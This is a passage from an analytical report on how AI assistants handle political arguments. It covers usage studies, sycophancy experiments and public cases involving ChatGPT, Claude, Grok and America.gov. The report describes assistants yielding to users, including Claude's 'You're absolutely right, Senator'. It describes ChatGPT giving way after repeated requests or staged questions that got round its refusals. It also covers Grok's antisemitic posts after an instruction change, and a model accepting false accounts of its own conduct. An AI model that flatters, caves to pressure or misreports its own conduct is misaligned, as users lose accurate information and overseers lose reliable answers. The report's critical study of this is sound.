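Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to sort the users' messages in 4.30 million published conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9% of the conversations touched on politics, defined broadly enough to include both elections and help with a government form. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information and about a quarter asked for help with writing or a document. Only 9.4%, or about 23,400 messages, gave an opinion or argued.

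The largest of the three collections is WildChat, from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Politics came up in 3.3% of the conversations, and users stated a position of their own in 8.2% of those, or roughly one conversation in 370 overall. The true figure may be lower, because human coders who checked a test sample rejected 23% of the messages the classifier had labelled political.

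Longer conversations were more often political. In WildChat the share rose from 2.6% of conversations with a single message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this as a sign that people work through political problems over several turns. But a conversation counted as political if even one message was, so long conversations had more chances to qualify. If every message independently had a 2.6% chance of being political, the share among conversations of eleven messages would be

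1 − (1 − 0.026)¹¹ ≈ 0.25,

which is twice what Zu found. The rise with length therefore doesn't show that anyone stayed to argue.

People argue more when politics is heated. When the Associated Press called the 2024 US election for Donald Trump, the share of American political conversations in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. Neither share changed clearly in other countries. An assistant may therefore face the most pressure in the weeks when its answers about elections matter most.

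There seems to be no published count of how often users press the same political claim over many turns. Zu coded each user message separately and left out the assistants' replies, so one can't tell from the results whether a user repeated a claim or whether the assistant gave way. Aldahoul and colleagues analyzed only American WildChat conversations of three turns or fewer. This excluded 474 of the 1,493 political conversations, including any in which a user pressed a claim for longer. The logs are public, so someone could still count these cases.

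### How far the assistant follows

The best evidence on this comes from *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 266 American adults and assigned each person one of 50 disputed questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement opposing their view. The others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes and five messages, with the model set to take the opposite side. In half of these debates, the model also had a profile of the participant, including age, occupation and opinions on related subjects.

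Afterwards the researchers asked the model to rate its own agreement with the claim, given the conversation so far, and compared this rating with its assigned side. On a five-point scale, the model had moved by an average of 1.19 points without the profile and 1.48 with it. Participants moved by 0.87 points without the profile and 0.93 with it, but those who had only read a statement moved by 0.75, so the debates added little or nothing. The gap between person and model shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The model moved more than the person in 90 of the 166 debates, and the person moved more in 43.

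On average, the model moved towards neutral but didn't change sides. The simulated users in the Brazilian experiment usually got the assistants to agree with them, but no one had told those assistants to oppose the user.

Some of GPT-4o's movement may come from how Jiang and colleagues measured it. They checked that its opening arguments took the assigned side, but they set its starting score themselves instead of asking the model for one. That score was at or near the end of the scale, so almost any later answer would count as a move towards the participant. The difference the profile made is also small enough to be due to chance.

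The researchers looked at what kinds of messages preceded a shift in the model's position. The model's next reply shifted 41% of the time when participants reasoned step by step, and about 40% of the time when they appealed to emotion or told a personal story. The researchers single out stories as especially effective, but these rates are practically the same, which is more worrying. One participant had come to love volunteering only because school required it, which is some evidence about compulsory community service. Another said that selling location data felt dystopian, which is hardly evidence. The model replied that it "can feel intrusive," and the researchers counted this as a shift too, although the reply could just have been polite.

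Shifts became less common as the debates went on. This is some evidence against the idea that each concession makes the next one easier, at least when people argue without a plan. Unlike the resident, nobody in the study was collecting small agreements to use later.

Participants noticed that the model had moved closer to their views, but they underestimated how much. In the debates without a profile, they perceived the gap narrowing by about 29% of their rating scale, while the measured gap narrowed by about 44% of its scale. A user who misses part of this shift may mistake the assistant's final position for its independent view.

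People who only want information behave differently. In *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to question ChatGPT in preparation for an imaginary chat with neighbours. The topics were artificial sweeteners, microplastics, the rebuilding of a highway, and three controversial ones: COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and immigration.

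Most people asked plain questions. Xue and colleagues looked for eight techniques that OpenAI recommends, such as giving an example or asking for sources, and report that 19.1% of users tried at least one. That figure is 179 of all 937 participants, but only 747 conversations were usable, and among those the share is 24%. Better-educated and Democratic-leaning participants used the techniques more. Only five people asked ChatGPT to adopt a persona. A few challenged it, including one who asked, "Why do you defend illegal immigration?"

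ChatGPT's replies on the controversial topics had more links, more complex language, and fewer headings and bullet points. This held after the researchers accounted for how the users themselves wrote, so the model was adapting to the subject as well as to the person. But they measured style, and a reply can become more complex without moving towards the user's opinion. People who received more complex replies liked ChatGPT less, but ended up more favourable to vaccines and immigration and more worried about climate change. This is weak evidence that complex replies persuade, because the researchers didn't assign complexity at random and asked different questions about attitudes before and after the conversation.

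### Flattery and persuasion are separate things

*The AI's Poker Face* asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Then 452 of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the rest recorded their thoughts alone. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of the two positions if it could or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. In the table, a negative shift is a move towards "not far enough" on an eleven-point scale.

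| Position given to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion, relative to no conversation | Sycophantic conversations | Conversations with new evidence from the model | Conversations that engaged with the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.37 | 98% | 73% | 74% |
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87% | 98% | 85% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 87% | 88% | 52% |

To see whether the model converged on the user, the researchers turned every turn of speech into a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then computed the cosine distance between two lists, *u* and *v*:

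distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The study compared each turn with the opening of the conversation and with everything the user said. Users strayed further than the model did. The model started moving towards the user's language late in the conversation only when it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, and even then it drifted away from that language overall. The estimates for those late turns are very uncertain.

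This measure also doesn't reliably show whether the model gave in. "Feminism has gone too far" and "feminism has not gone far enough" share a subject and most of their words, so their lists are likely to be close together. A model could adopt the user's vocabulary while rejecting the user's view, or reverse its stance with hardly any change in distance. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

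They measured sycophancy separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each transcript and judged whether GPT-4o had reinforced the user's opinion and avoided a real challenge. Its judgements matched a human coder's about 92% of the time on a test sample. A conversation could count as sycophantic even if GPT-4o disagreed, as long as it softened the disagreement so much that the user's view went effectively unchallenged. So the 98% in the table doesn't mean that GPT-4o changed its position in nearly every conversation. When it had no assigned position, it was sycophantic with almost everyone but still moved people, on average, in a feminist direction.

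The researchers therefore separate what a model argues from how it treats the user. In their analysis, sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (−0.05 points). But people in sycophantic conversations felt more in agreement with the model, by 2.65 points on an eleven-point scale, and found it 1.70 points more persuasive.

The separation is useful, but the evidence that flattery doesn't affect opinions is weak. Only around 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, which leaves little to compare the others with. The margin of error runs from about −0.54 to +0.44 points, wide enough to include an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift in the first row. An average can also hide reinforcement, since flattery could push feminists one way and their critics the other. The researchers found no clear sign that the association depended on people's starting opinions, but the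 shortage of unflattering conversations limits that check too. The experiments reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also suggest that flattery does affect opinions.

The persuasion experiment on political lean left open whether a model argues less well against its own inclination. In this study, GPT-4o apparently did. When it had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite case. It also hedged and changed the subject more often. The researchers acknowledge that good arguments for that side may be scarcer. Either way, an assistant that dodges a user's reasons hasn't been persuaded by them, so a transcript in which it stops objecting is doubtful evidence that it changed its mind.

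The researchers chose GPT-4o partly because earlier work had found it highly sycophantic, and OpenAI has since retired it. The 98% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current assistants.

### When the assistant opposes the user

If an assistant doesn't change its position, the user may become more committed to their own. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three had the same facts, but one framed them in favour of cutting the budget, one in favour of raising it, and one neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction of the chatbot's framing, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. These people ended up more committed to their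 original preference, which psychologists call a *backfire effect*.

The result is tentative. Some people give a stronger answer the second time regardless of what they read in between, so the fair comparison is with those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Another 178 people joined the study but didn't finish it, and they may have included those most annoyed by their chatbot. In the voice experiment, people who initially disagreed with the model moved more than others when it argued the feminist side, although they also had more room to move. Disagreement from an assistant evidently doesn't always backfire, and the fear that it might is a weak reason for the assistant to give in.

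### Do people want to hear their own side?

The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer ran the survey of 10,007 Americans that found a perceived left-wing slant in most models. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, Hall writes that Democrats in the survey preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but that both groups liked neutral answers the most. Polarization Research Lab adds that users reported being more satisfied when models were told to be neutral.

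This is encouraging because it suggests that a deployer could make an assistant steadier without making it less popular. But the participants were comparing finished answers side by side, and the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone who has just spent ten minutes persuading an assistant that a regulator is murderous may feel differently about a neutral reply. Hall himself suspects that people want neutrality when they think it over, but in the moment prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. He cites other research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed.

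The voice experiment suggests that the conflict may be milder than it looks. People enjoyed the conversation even when the model argued for a position, and their enjoyment was associated with the model's manner, which included validation and softened disagreement. An assistant might therefore stay neutral and still be pleasant to talk to. No experiment has yet varied stance and manner independently in long political conversations to find out which one users would miss.

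### People who want an admission, and people who see it

Participants in these experiments had little reason to try hard. Researchers gave them a topic, paid them and set a minimum number of messages, and most sent about that many. The conversations collected by Xue and colleagues averaged 5.6 turns, with a minimum of five, and most people in the defence study stopped at the required six.

A person who wants an assistant to call officials murderers picks the subject, starts again after each failure and stops at the reply they were after. Averages are misleading about such people. If an approach works in only 5% of conversations, a study would rightly report that the assistant nearly always holds firm. Yet someone who tries it in 20 separate conversations has a chance of

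1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Published transcripts probably come disproportionately from people like this.

The logs may reflect the same selection. In ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to share by public link, people stated a position in 27.8% of the political conversations, more than three times the rate in WildChat. Users may have shared these conversations because they contained an argument, or argued because they meant to share the result, and Zu's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

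The experiments also leave out people who see only the last reply. A researcher could show one group the resident's final screenshot and another group all six turns, then ask both whether the assistant had reached its verdict independently and whether they now thought worse of the regulator. None of these studies did anything like this. Hall's survey came closest, because its participants judged answers without any surrounding conversation, but those answers hadn't come from a longer argument that the participants couldn't see.

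## Public cases and what a transcript can prove

People sometimes publish their arguments with an assistant, usually to show that it conceded something. The best-documented cases differ in what the user did and how much of the conversation the public could see.

### Seven requests for a song

In December 2022, Eve Gaumond asked ChatGPT for a song called "She Was Smart for a Woman". *It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023), an article for the legal website Lawfare, reproduces several of the results. ChatGPT either refused or wrote about a capable heroine whom other people held back. Gaumond then asked, in one request after another, for the woman to fail, to fail every time, to be less clever than the men, and to be ashamed of it. On the seventh request, ChatGPT wrote that she was "not as smart as the men" and couldn't keep up with them, although it still ended by encouraging her.

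Gaumond insisted but gave no argument. ChatGPT wrote the song Gaumond requested, after a series of requests that each described it more exactly, but never itself asserted that women are less intelligent. The case shows that persistence overcame a restriction, which is only part of what happened with the city's assistant.

By the next morning, ChatGPT was ending every version on an encouraging note, whatever Gaumond tried. She and Wittes suspected that OpenAI had adjusted it overnight. That is possible, but they didn't count how many conversations ended each way. An unchanged model that gave in about half the time could easily have produced the same results over the two days.

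A month later, Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for a podcast, and it said it would not write a poem containing the phrase. Gaumond got such a poem on her second try, with a note saying that the phrase reinforces gender bias. She then used a method closer to the resident's. ChatGPT had refused to write a speech by the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, so she asked ordinary history questions until it identified him and described one of his real speeches. When she asked for that speech as a screenplay, ChatGPT complied, and OpenAI's software turned the text orange and added a warning underneath.

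The interview also shows that an assistant's account of its own conduct is unreliable. Wittes mistakenly told ChatGPT that it had written a Himmler speech for somebody else; the speech he had in mind was by Joseph Goebbels. ChatGPT had no record of other people's conversations, yet it explained why such a speech would be wrong without questioning whether it had written one.

### Gaza, argued from both sides

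Supporters and critics of Israel have both tried to settle whether it committed genocide in Gaza by asking AI assistants. Their methods are instructive, but the assistants' replies are not evidence about the war.

In *Q&A on THE 'GENOCIDE' ACCUSATION (against Israel)*, Gil-White summarises a conversation with ChatGPT that began without naming the parties. "Entity A" openly intends genocide and attacks the civilians of "State S", which strikes back but tries to protect civilians on the other side. In the fuller version, State S warns those civilians with leaflets and telephone calls, while Entity A hides its fighters among them. ChatGPT replied that it was "not possible to reasonably or legally interpret that State S is committing genocide". Gil-White then asked whether the public record on Israel and Hamas fitted the description. He said that a simple yes would do but that he would want an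 explanation for a no, and ChatGPT answered "Yes."

Leaving out the names is reasonable because it can show whether an assistant applies a definition consistently when it doesn't know whom the answer will help. But people who disagree about Gaza mostly disagree about whether a description like this one is accurate and complete, and ChatGPT answered that question with a single "Yes". One of Gil-White's readers objected that leaders of the real state had spoken of removing the whole population and had cut off its water and electricity. In *Can chatGPT distinguish truth from propaganda?*, Gil-White replied that these were claims about Israel, not State S, and that ChatGPT had judged the match from its own information, so his case rests almost entirely on that one-word answer.

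When a different reader asked ChatGPT the question directly, it replied that there were serious grounds to consider that Israel's actions "may fit" the definition of genocide. Gil-White considers such first answers a "party line" that collapses under challenge, and he continued the reader's conversation to demonstrate this.

His continuation took 17 messages. He first got ChatGPT to concede that the Gaza death toll came from a ministry under Hamas's control and deserved scepticism. It then agreed that Hamas's charter expressed genocidal intent. After he objected to its more cautious wording, it called the 7 October 2023 attack an act of genocide. Next it listed the Israeli army's measures to protect civilians. Finally, he asked whether it wanted to reconsider its first answer. It replied that the facts "don't clearly show" an Israeli intent to destroy the Palestinians as such, and concluded,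 "That is not genocide."

Part of this could be a justified update, because efforts to spare civilians are relevant to intent. But Hamas's intentions are little evidence of Israel's, since either side, both or neither could be guilty. Gil-White didn't ask for evidence pointing the other way, such as statements by Israeli officials. The last step also goes further than the earlier answers justify. "May fit the definition" and "the facts don't clearly show intent" are compatible, so ChatGPT had become more cautious without contradicting its first answer. Only the closing sentence treated an accusation that was not clearly proved as false.

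Two of the four tests would be easy to run here. A tester could ask whether the description fits Israel and Hamas before asking what follows from it. In the original, ChatGPT had already dismissed accusations against State S as "bad-faith political warfare" before State S was identified. The tester could also use the reader's objection to write an opposite description, in which State S's leaders call for removing a population and cut off its water. If ChatGPT also accepted that description as a good fit, the method would support either verdict, depending on who wrote the description.

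*Alignment Crisis*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues for the opposite conclusion by asking both whether the Holocaust was genocide and whether Israel's treatment of Palestinians is. In the sample answers, the assistant says yes to the first and calls the second a complex legal and political question. The post concludes that developers have deliberately trained assistants to excuse the allies of Western governments.

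Comparing the answers to two questions is a better start than showing one answer. But the Holocaust and the war in Gaza differ in more than the politics of the accused. Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" during the Holocaust, largely to describe Nazi policy, and historians have had eighty years to study the records. An assistant might therefore answer differently because one question is settled and the other is not. To check whether alliances explain the difference instead, a tester would add an unsettled accusation against a government not allied with the West, such as China over its treatment of the Uyghurs. If the assistant calls that a complex question too, alliances are not the explanation.

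The post names no models, gives no dates and doesn't say how many times anyone asked. It also proposes giving an assistant a checklist of facts and asking whether they amount to genocide, but only predicts what would happen. The checklist includes a stated intent to destroy the group, which assumes the most disputed element, much as Gil-White's description of State S nearly rules it out. The post also counts an assistant as faulty unless it can state that Israel is committing genocide, so a cautious answer fails even if caution is right.

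The post uses single questions, so it cannot show an assistant changing its position. *Grokking the Gaza Genocide* (2026) is a closer counterpart to Gil-White's conversation. It describes having Claude compile two documents and then giving them to Grok. One set out the evidence for genocide and rated the credibility of the sources, and the other disputed an article in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia made by Grok's developer, xAI. Before reading them, Grok had referred to "allegations" with arguments on both sides, though it already described the evidence as clearly imbalanced. Afterward, it wrote an essay that called the events genocide.

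The documents reported findings by UN investigators, a vote of genocide scholars and the conclusions of human rights groups. These would give a fair-minded reader who hadn't known of them good reason to change position somewhat. But the documents also contained instructions, including one not to "both-sides" genocide, so the instructions as well as the evidence may have influenced Grok's verdict. A tester could remove the instructions, keep the facts and see whether the verdict stayed the same. She could also have an assistant prepare an equally thorough set of documents for the other side.

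The two conversations about Gaza involved different products and probably took place in different years, so they don't show that any one assistant would accept both verdicts. The Brazilian experiment could show this because it sent users with opposite views to the same assistant.

Gil-White and *Grokking the Gaza Genocide* do agree that an assistant's first answer is the product of training and its answer after argument is honest reasoning. Both quote the assistants endorsing this theory. It may be partly right, since first answers do tend to repeat what is common in the training text. But the assistants' endorsements don't confirm it, because a user who can argue an assistant out of its view of a war can also persuade it to accept a theory about itself.

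### A senator asks about a moratorium

On 19 March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders published a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude about privacy and artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that the video drew attention partly because Claude reversed its position after he pushed back. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) prints the exchange.

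Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on new data centres, asked Claude whether there should be one. Claude replied that there were real trade-offs. It said a moratorium would buy time to introduce safeguards, but "the more targeted approach might be stronger", meaning strict rules on collecting and using data. Sanders answered that this might well be the better approach, but that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent it. He asked whether a moratorium made sense given that. Claude replied, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." It then called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

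Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, considers this plain sycophancy and says Claude folded "because a human told it to". That leaves out the reason Sanders gave. A second-best policy can be sensible when the best one has no chance, and an assistant that ignored this would have been obtuse. But the reason doesn't justify Claude's "absolutely right". If the companies can block rules on data, they can presumably also block a moratorium, which would hurt them more and would have to pass the same Congress. A better reply would have granted the point about lobbying and asked why a moratorium was more likely to pass.

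The exchange also took only two turns. Claude had already given several alarming answers about privacy, which may have helped Sanders persuade it, but there was no chain of small agreements leading to the moratorium. And a moratorium isn't obviously an extreme conclusion, since Claude hadn't rejected it when Sanders first asked.

Masnick also objects that nobody outside Sanders's team knows what Claude had been given before the video began, or whether there was a system prompt. To show how much this matters, he told Claude that he was writing a critical article and wanted to show how silly the exercise was, then interviewed it himself. Claude went along with this and described its earlier reversal as giving in to social pressure. Masnick says his own interview is as worthless as the senator's.

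His transcript proves his point in a way he may not have intended. He asked Claude about the moment when it agreed "after Sanders told it that it was 'being naive'". According to the exchange he had printed, Claude called itself naive, and Sanders never said it. Claude accepted the mistaken account and based its reply on it, without mentioning the argument about lobbying.

The video had defenders. Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*, commented only that "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues", a judgement of the answers that doesn't address how Sanders got them. Several of his readers replied that Claude knew whom it was talking to. Gizmodo said the answers mostly affirmed what people already knew about data collection, and gave Sanders credit for keeping the subject in view. It also reported a comparison someone posted online, in which Claude described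 extensive data collection when told the user was Sanders and played it down when told the user was Donald Trump. One pair of replies can't show that this happens reliably, but it would be a serious fault if it did.

Not everyone who supported the policy approved of the video. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, calls a moratorium essential but says Claude's answers merely confirmed the direction of the senator's questions. None of these commentators quotes a response from Anthropic.

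### Grok's instructions and its users

An assistant can also make an extreme political statement because its deployer changed its instructions. In May 2025, Grok began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early on 14 May (The Decoder, 2025), and it then published Grok's system prompts. On that account, no user had argued Grok into making the claims. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and xAI had not said whether the same modification was responsible.

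The July 2025 incident had a more complicated cause. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's fuller explanation, which was that an update late on 7 July had brought back old instructions that stayed live for 16 hours. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

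According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already introduced, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. On X, the context may include posts by people who never addressed Grok. A user who called on Grok beneath a string of hateful posts didn't need to argue for those views, because Grok had been instructed to match them. Musk mostly blamed users, while xAI blamed the instructions. xAI's explanation fits the facts better, since Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

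A screenshot of one post and Grok's reply would look much the same under either explanation. xAI says it found the responsible lines through "ablations", removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. The company had an interest in blaming old code, but it was also the only party that could run this test, because outsiders with a transcript didn't have the original instructions.

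### What one conversation proves

A genuine transcript proves that an assistant gave a certain reply once, which can disprove a claim that it never does. ChatGPT told Wittes that it would not write a poem containing a certain phrase, and one such poem proved it wrong. If a deployer promises that its assistant never accuses named officials of crimes, a single authentic conversation can refute the promise and justify an investigation.

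A transcript also lets readers check whether the reasons in it support the conclusion. For example, readers can see that Hamas's charter is not evidence of Israel's intentions without rerunning Gil-White's conversation. But the transcript can't show whether those reasons caused the final answer.

Nor does it show how often the assistant behaves this way. Suppose a tester decides in advance to hold *n* separate conversations, reports all of them, and finds that the assistant gives in every time. If the assistant's true rate of giving in is *r*, the probability of that result is *r*ⁿ. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at least

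0.05^(1/*n*).

That minimum is only 5% with one conversation, about 55% with five, and about 86% with 20. Even the 5% doesn't apply if someone kept trying and published only the transcript of the attempt that worked.

Systematic tests avoid this problem. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine configurations of models from four companies with 90 conversations about armed conflict, looking for faults such as genocide denial and false equivalence between documented atrocities. This gives a failure rate for each configuration, but Kryshtal wrote the scenarios to provoke such faults, so the rates would not apply to ordinary conversations.

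Readers may also not see everything the assistant read. A ChatGPT user can share a conversation by link, which is harder to fake than a screenshot because OpenAI hosts the text. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that a user's standing instructions apply to every chat and that people who open a shared link don't see them. A user could tell ChatGPT in those instructions to be blunt about a certain government, then share a chat in which he seems to have asked only an innocent question.

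Memory is also hidden from readers. ChatGPT can show its user which past chats, saved details or files contributed to a reply, but OpenAI says that shared links omit this information and that even the user's own list may be incomplete. OpenAI also says that a link from a personal account doesn't automatically include messages added later. If the assistant took back its accusation in the next reply, readers of the link might not know.

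These gaps affect Gil-White's demonstration too. His reader began the conversation and he continued it, so both people's settings may have shaped it. Gil-White may have had no custom instructions and no memory turned on, but the published text doesn't show this either way.

### What a credible report should disclose

Anyone who publishes a conversation as evidence about an assistant can remove most of these doubts by reporting the following:

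- **The product, model version and date.** Gil-White says of one conversation that he was using "GPT 4", which could mean more than one version. *Grokking the Gaza Genocide* credits its documents to Claude Opus 4.5 in one place and Claude Opus 4.6 in another.
- **Everything else in the context.** This covers any system prompt, custom instructions, memory and attached files. Masnick admitted that he had primed Claude, and his readers could discount its answers accordingly.
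- **The whole conversation**, from the first message to the last, including any messages the user edited and any replies he discarded and asked the assistant to write again.
- **Every attempt.** The report should say how many conversations the user held, when he decided to stop, and how many ended the same way. Gaumond and Wittes did part of this by describing the morning when ChatGPT would not cooperate and by trying again a month later.
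- **The answer without the argument**, from several new conversations and in more than one wording.
- **The result of arguing the other side** with the same assistant and the same settings.
- **How the user decided that the stance had changed**, particularly if the assistant only became more cautious or more polite.
- **The deployer's explanation**, if it gave one, and any change it is known to have made since.

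Some people will have good reasons not to publish all of this. An assistant's memory may contain medical or family details, and a company may not want to reveal its system prompt. A user can keep private details out of the conversation by turning off memory and custom instructions before starting, and saying so. If he is using a deployer's product, he has to describe the system prompt as unknown, so readers can't tell how much of the answer came from his argument and how much from the deployer's instructions.

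## Government assistants: what America.gov and others have said

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website where an assistant answers questions about the US government. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for other federal agencies, runs it. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the assistant uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages behind each answer. It only answers questions for now, but the site says that people will be able to use it to apply for services such as passports and Medicare in 2027.

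### Two days of answers and refusals

America.gov's assistant began contradicting the president almost at once. Trump has long claimed that fraud cost him the 2020 election. When the Associated Press asked about this, the assistant replied that there had been isolated election crimes but federal sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) quotes several other answers. Asked about Trump running again in 2028, the assistant cited the constitutional limit of two terms. It attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and still used the name Department of Defense, although Trump prefers Department of War.

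Two days before the launch, Trump repeated his claim that groceries had become much cheaper since Joe Biden left office. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, America.gov replied that official grocery prices "have not fallen sharply since January 2025" and gave figures showing that they had risen.

Legum's evidence against another of Trump's claims is less complete. Trump said tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden, and Legum answers with a count of 139 Chapter 12 bankruptcies in 2023. Chapter 12 is designed for family farmers, but some farmers use other kinds of bankruptcy, and the count covers only one of Biden's four years. Trump's claim is still almost certainly false, since those other bankruptcies would have to outnumber the Chapter 12 cases many times over.

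The refusals started while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked again about the 2020 election, and then whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, the assistant replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports getting refusals the next morning to questions about the election, the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. The table lists the reports in order.

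| When | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | Answered | Legum |
| 29 September, during the launch | The 2020 election | Answered, then refused | Weissert |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices again | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions about Trump's claims | Answered | Legum |
| 30 September, morning | The election, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Refused for some users, answered for others | Lotz |
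| 30 September, no time given | The 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, no time given | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The election, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Answered | Lotz |

The White House said only that it would keep updating America.gov to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". There seem to be no reports of further changes in the assistant's political answers between October and early December.

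### Who caused the refusals

Fortune published the Associated Press report under a headline saying that the White House made the chatbot stop answering. The report says that the site "began modifying its answers" but does not say who was responsible. In an article carried by The Straits Times, the news agency AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Legum says the administration "censored" the chatbot, but his only evidence is the sequence of answers. The GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the assistant's restrictions.

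The explanation could be innocent. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a factual question on a charged subject may be so close to the model's limit for political content that whether it gets an answer is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site stores some answers and reuses them for up to two hours, so a single refusal could reach many people.

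Chance alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. If the assistant randomly refused half of all such questions, the probability that Lotz and the editor would both get refusals on all three is

(1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.016.

Stored answers could make this coincidence much less remarkable. If the editor received copies of the replies Lotz had received, there were only three independent refusals, and the probability is 1/8. Reporters also had more reason to write about a run of refusals than about an ordinary morning of answers.

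A change in the settings would better explain the first day, because the Associated Press and Legum both got an answer first and a refusal to the same question later. The developers could prepare replies to particular questions, since Stan reports that a user who types "play Minecraft" gets a bureaucratic version of the poem that ends that game. But someone at the GSA, or at one of the companies supplying the models, could have made the change without an order from the White House. If the change was meant to protect the president, it was badly done, because on 30 September the assistant would not say who won the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim about inflation.

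Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that probability might explain the changes, but that the restrictions could also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants. Dated copies of the system prompt and any filters would help settle this. xAI published Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" incident in 2025, but nobody seems to have published America.gov's.

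### A correct answer is not a concession

Reporters asked America.gov ordinary questions about the election and grocery prices. It answered from official records in its first replies, so these were not extreme conclusions reached through argument. The answers embarrassed the administration because the records contradicted the president.

No published transcript, test or news report seems to show a user arguing America.gov into a sweeping accusation or a policy demand. This is only weak evidence that it would resist, since the reporters mostly asked single questions. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas said that initial analyses found its answers generally evidence-based and backed by government records. That is a good sign for accuracy, but it doesn't show how the assistant would respond to a user who kept arguing over many turns.

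The wording of a question alone may change the response. An Axios reporter in Florida got different responses when asking who won the 2020 election and when asking what federal sources say about who won. With only one reported try of each question, the difference could be due to chance.

The resident's method might partly work on a site like this. If he asked America.gov about the US medicines regulator, official pages could confirm how long the regulator took to approve a drug, and perhaps how many people die each year of the disease the drug treats. A rule against political commentary would probably stop the assistant from calling anyone a murderer, but it would still allow the earlier answers, each with a link to a government page, and he could publish them beside his own conclusion.

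### The Pentagon's assistant and a hypothetical strike

In December 2025, the US military introduced GenAI.mil, an assistant for its staff. In its launch statement, the War Department, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, said the technology had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and at American bases around the world. GenAI.mil started with a government version of Gemini. An article from Joint Base San Antonio, in Texas, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling every member of the department to start using it immediately. The article also says the tool reminds users to double-check its output.

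Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that, minutes after the launch, someone asked the assistant about a hypothetical case. A commander orders a missile strike on a boat he suspects of carrying drugs. When two survivors cling to the wreckage, he orders a second missile "to blow up the survivors". The assistant replied that several of these actions would clearly violate department policy and the laws of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said that a service member would have to disobey it.

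The evidence that this exchange took place is reasonable but thin. Someone anonymously posted a screenshot of it on Reddit, and an unnamed military source told Straight Arrow News that they had gotten a similar answer. The second report makes it less likely that the screenshot was faked. There seems to be no official confirmation, and nobody has published the assistant's system prompt.

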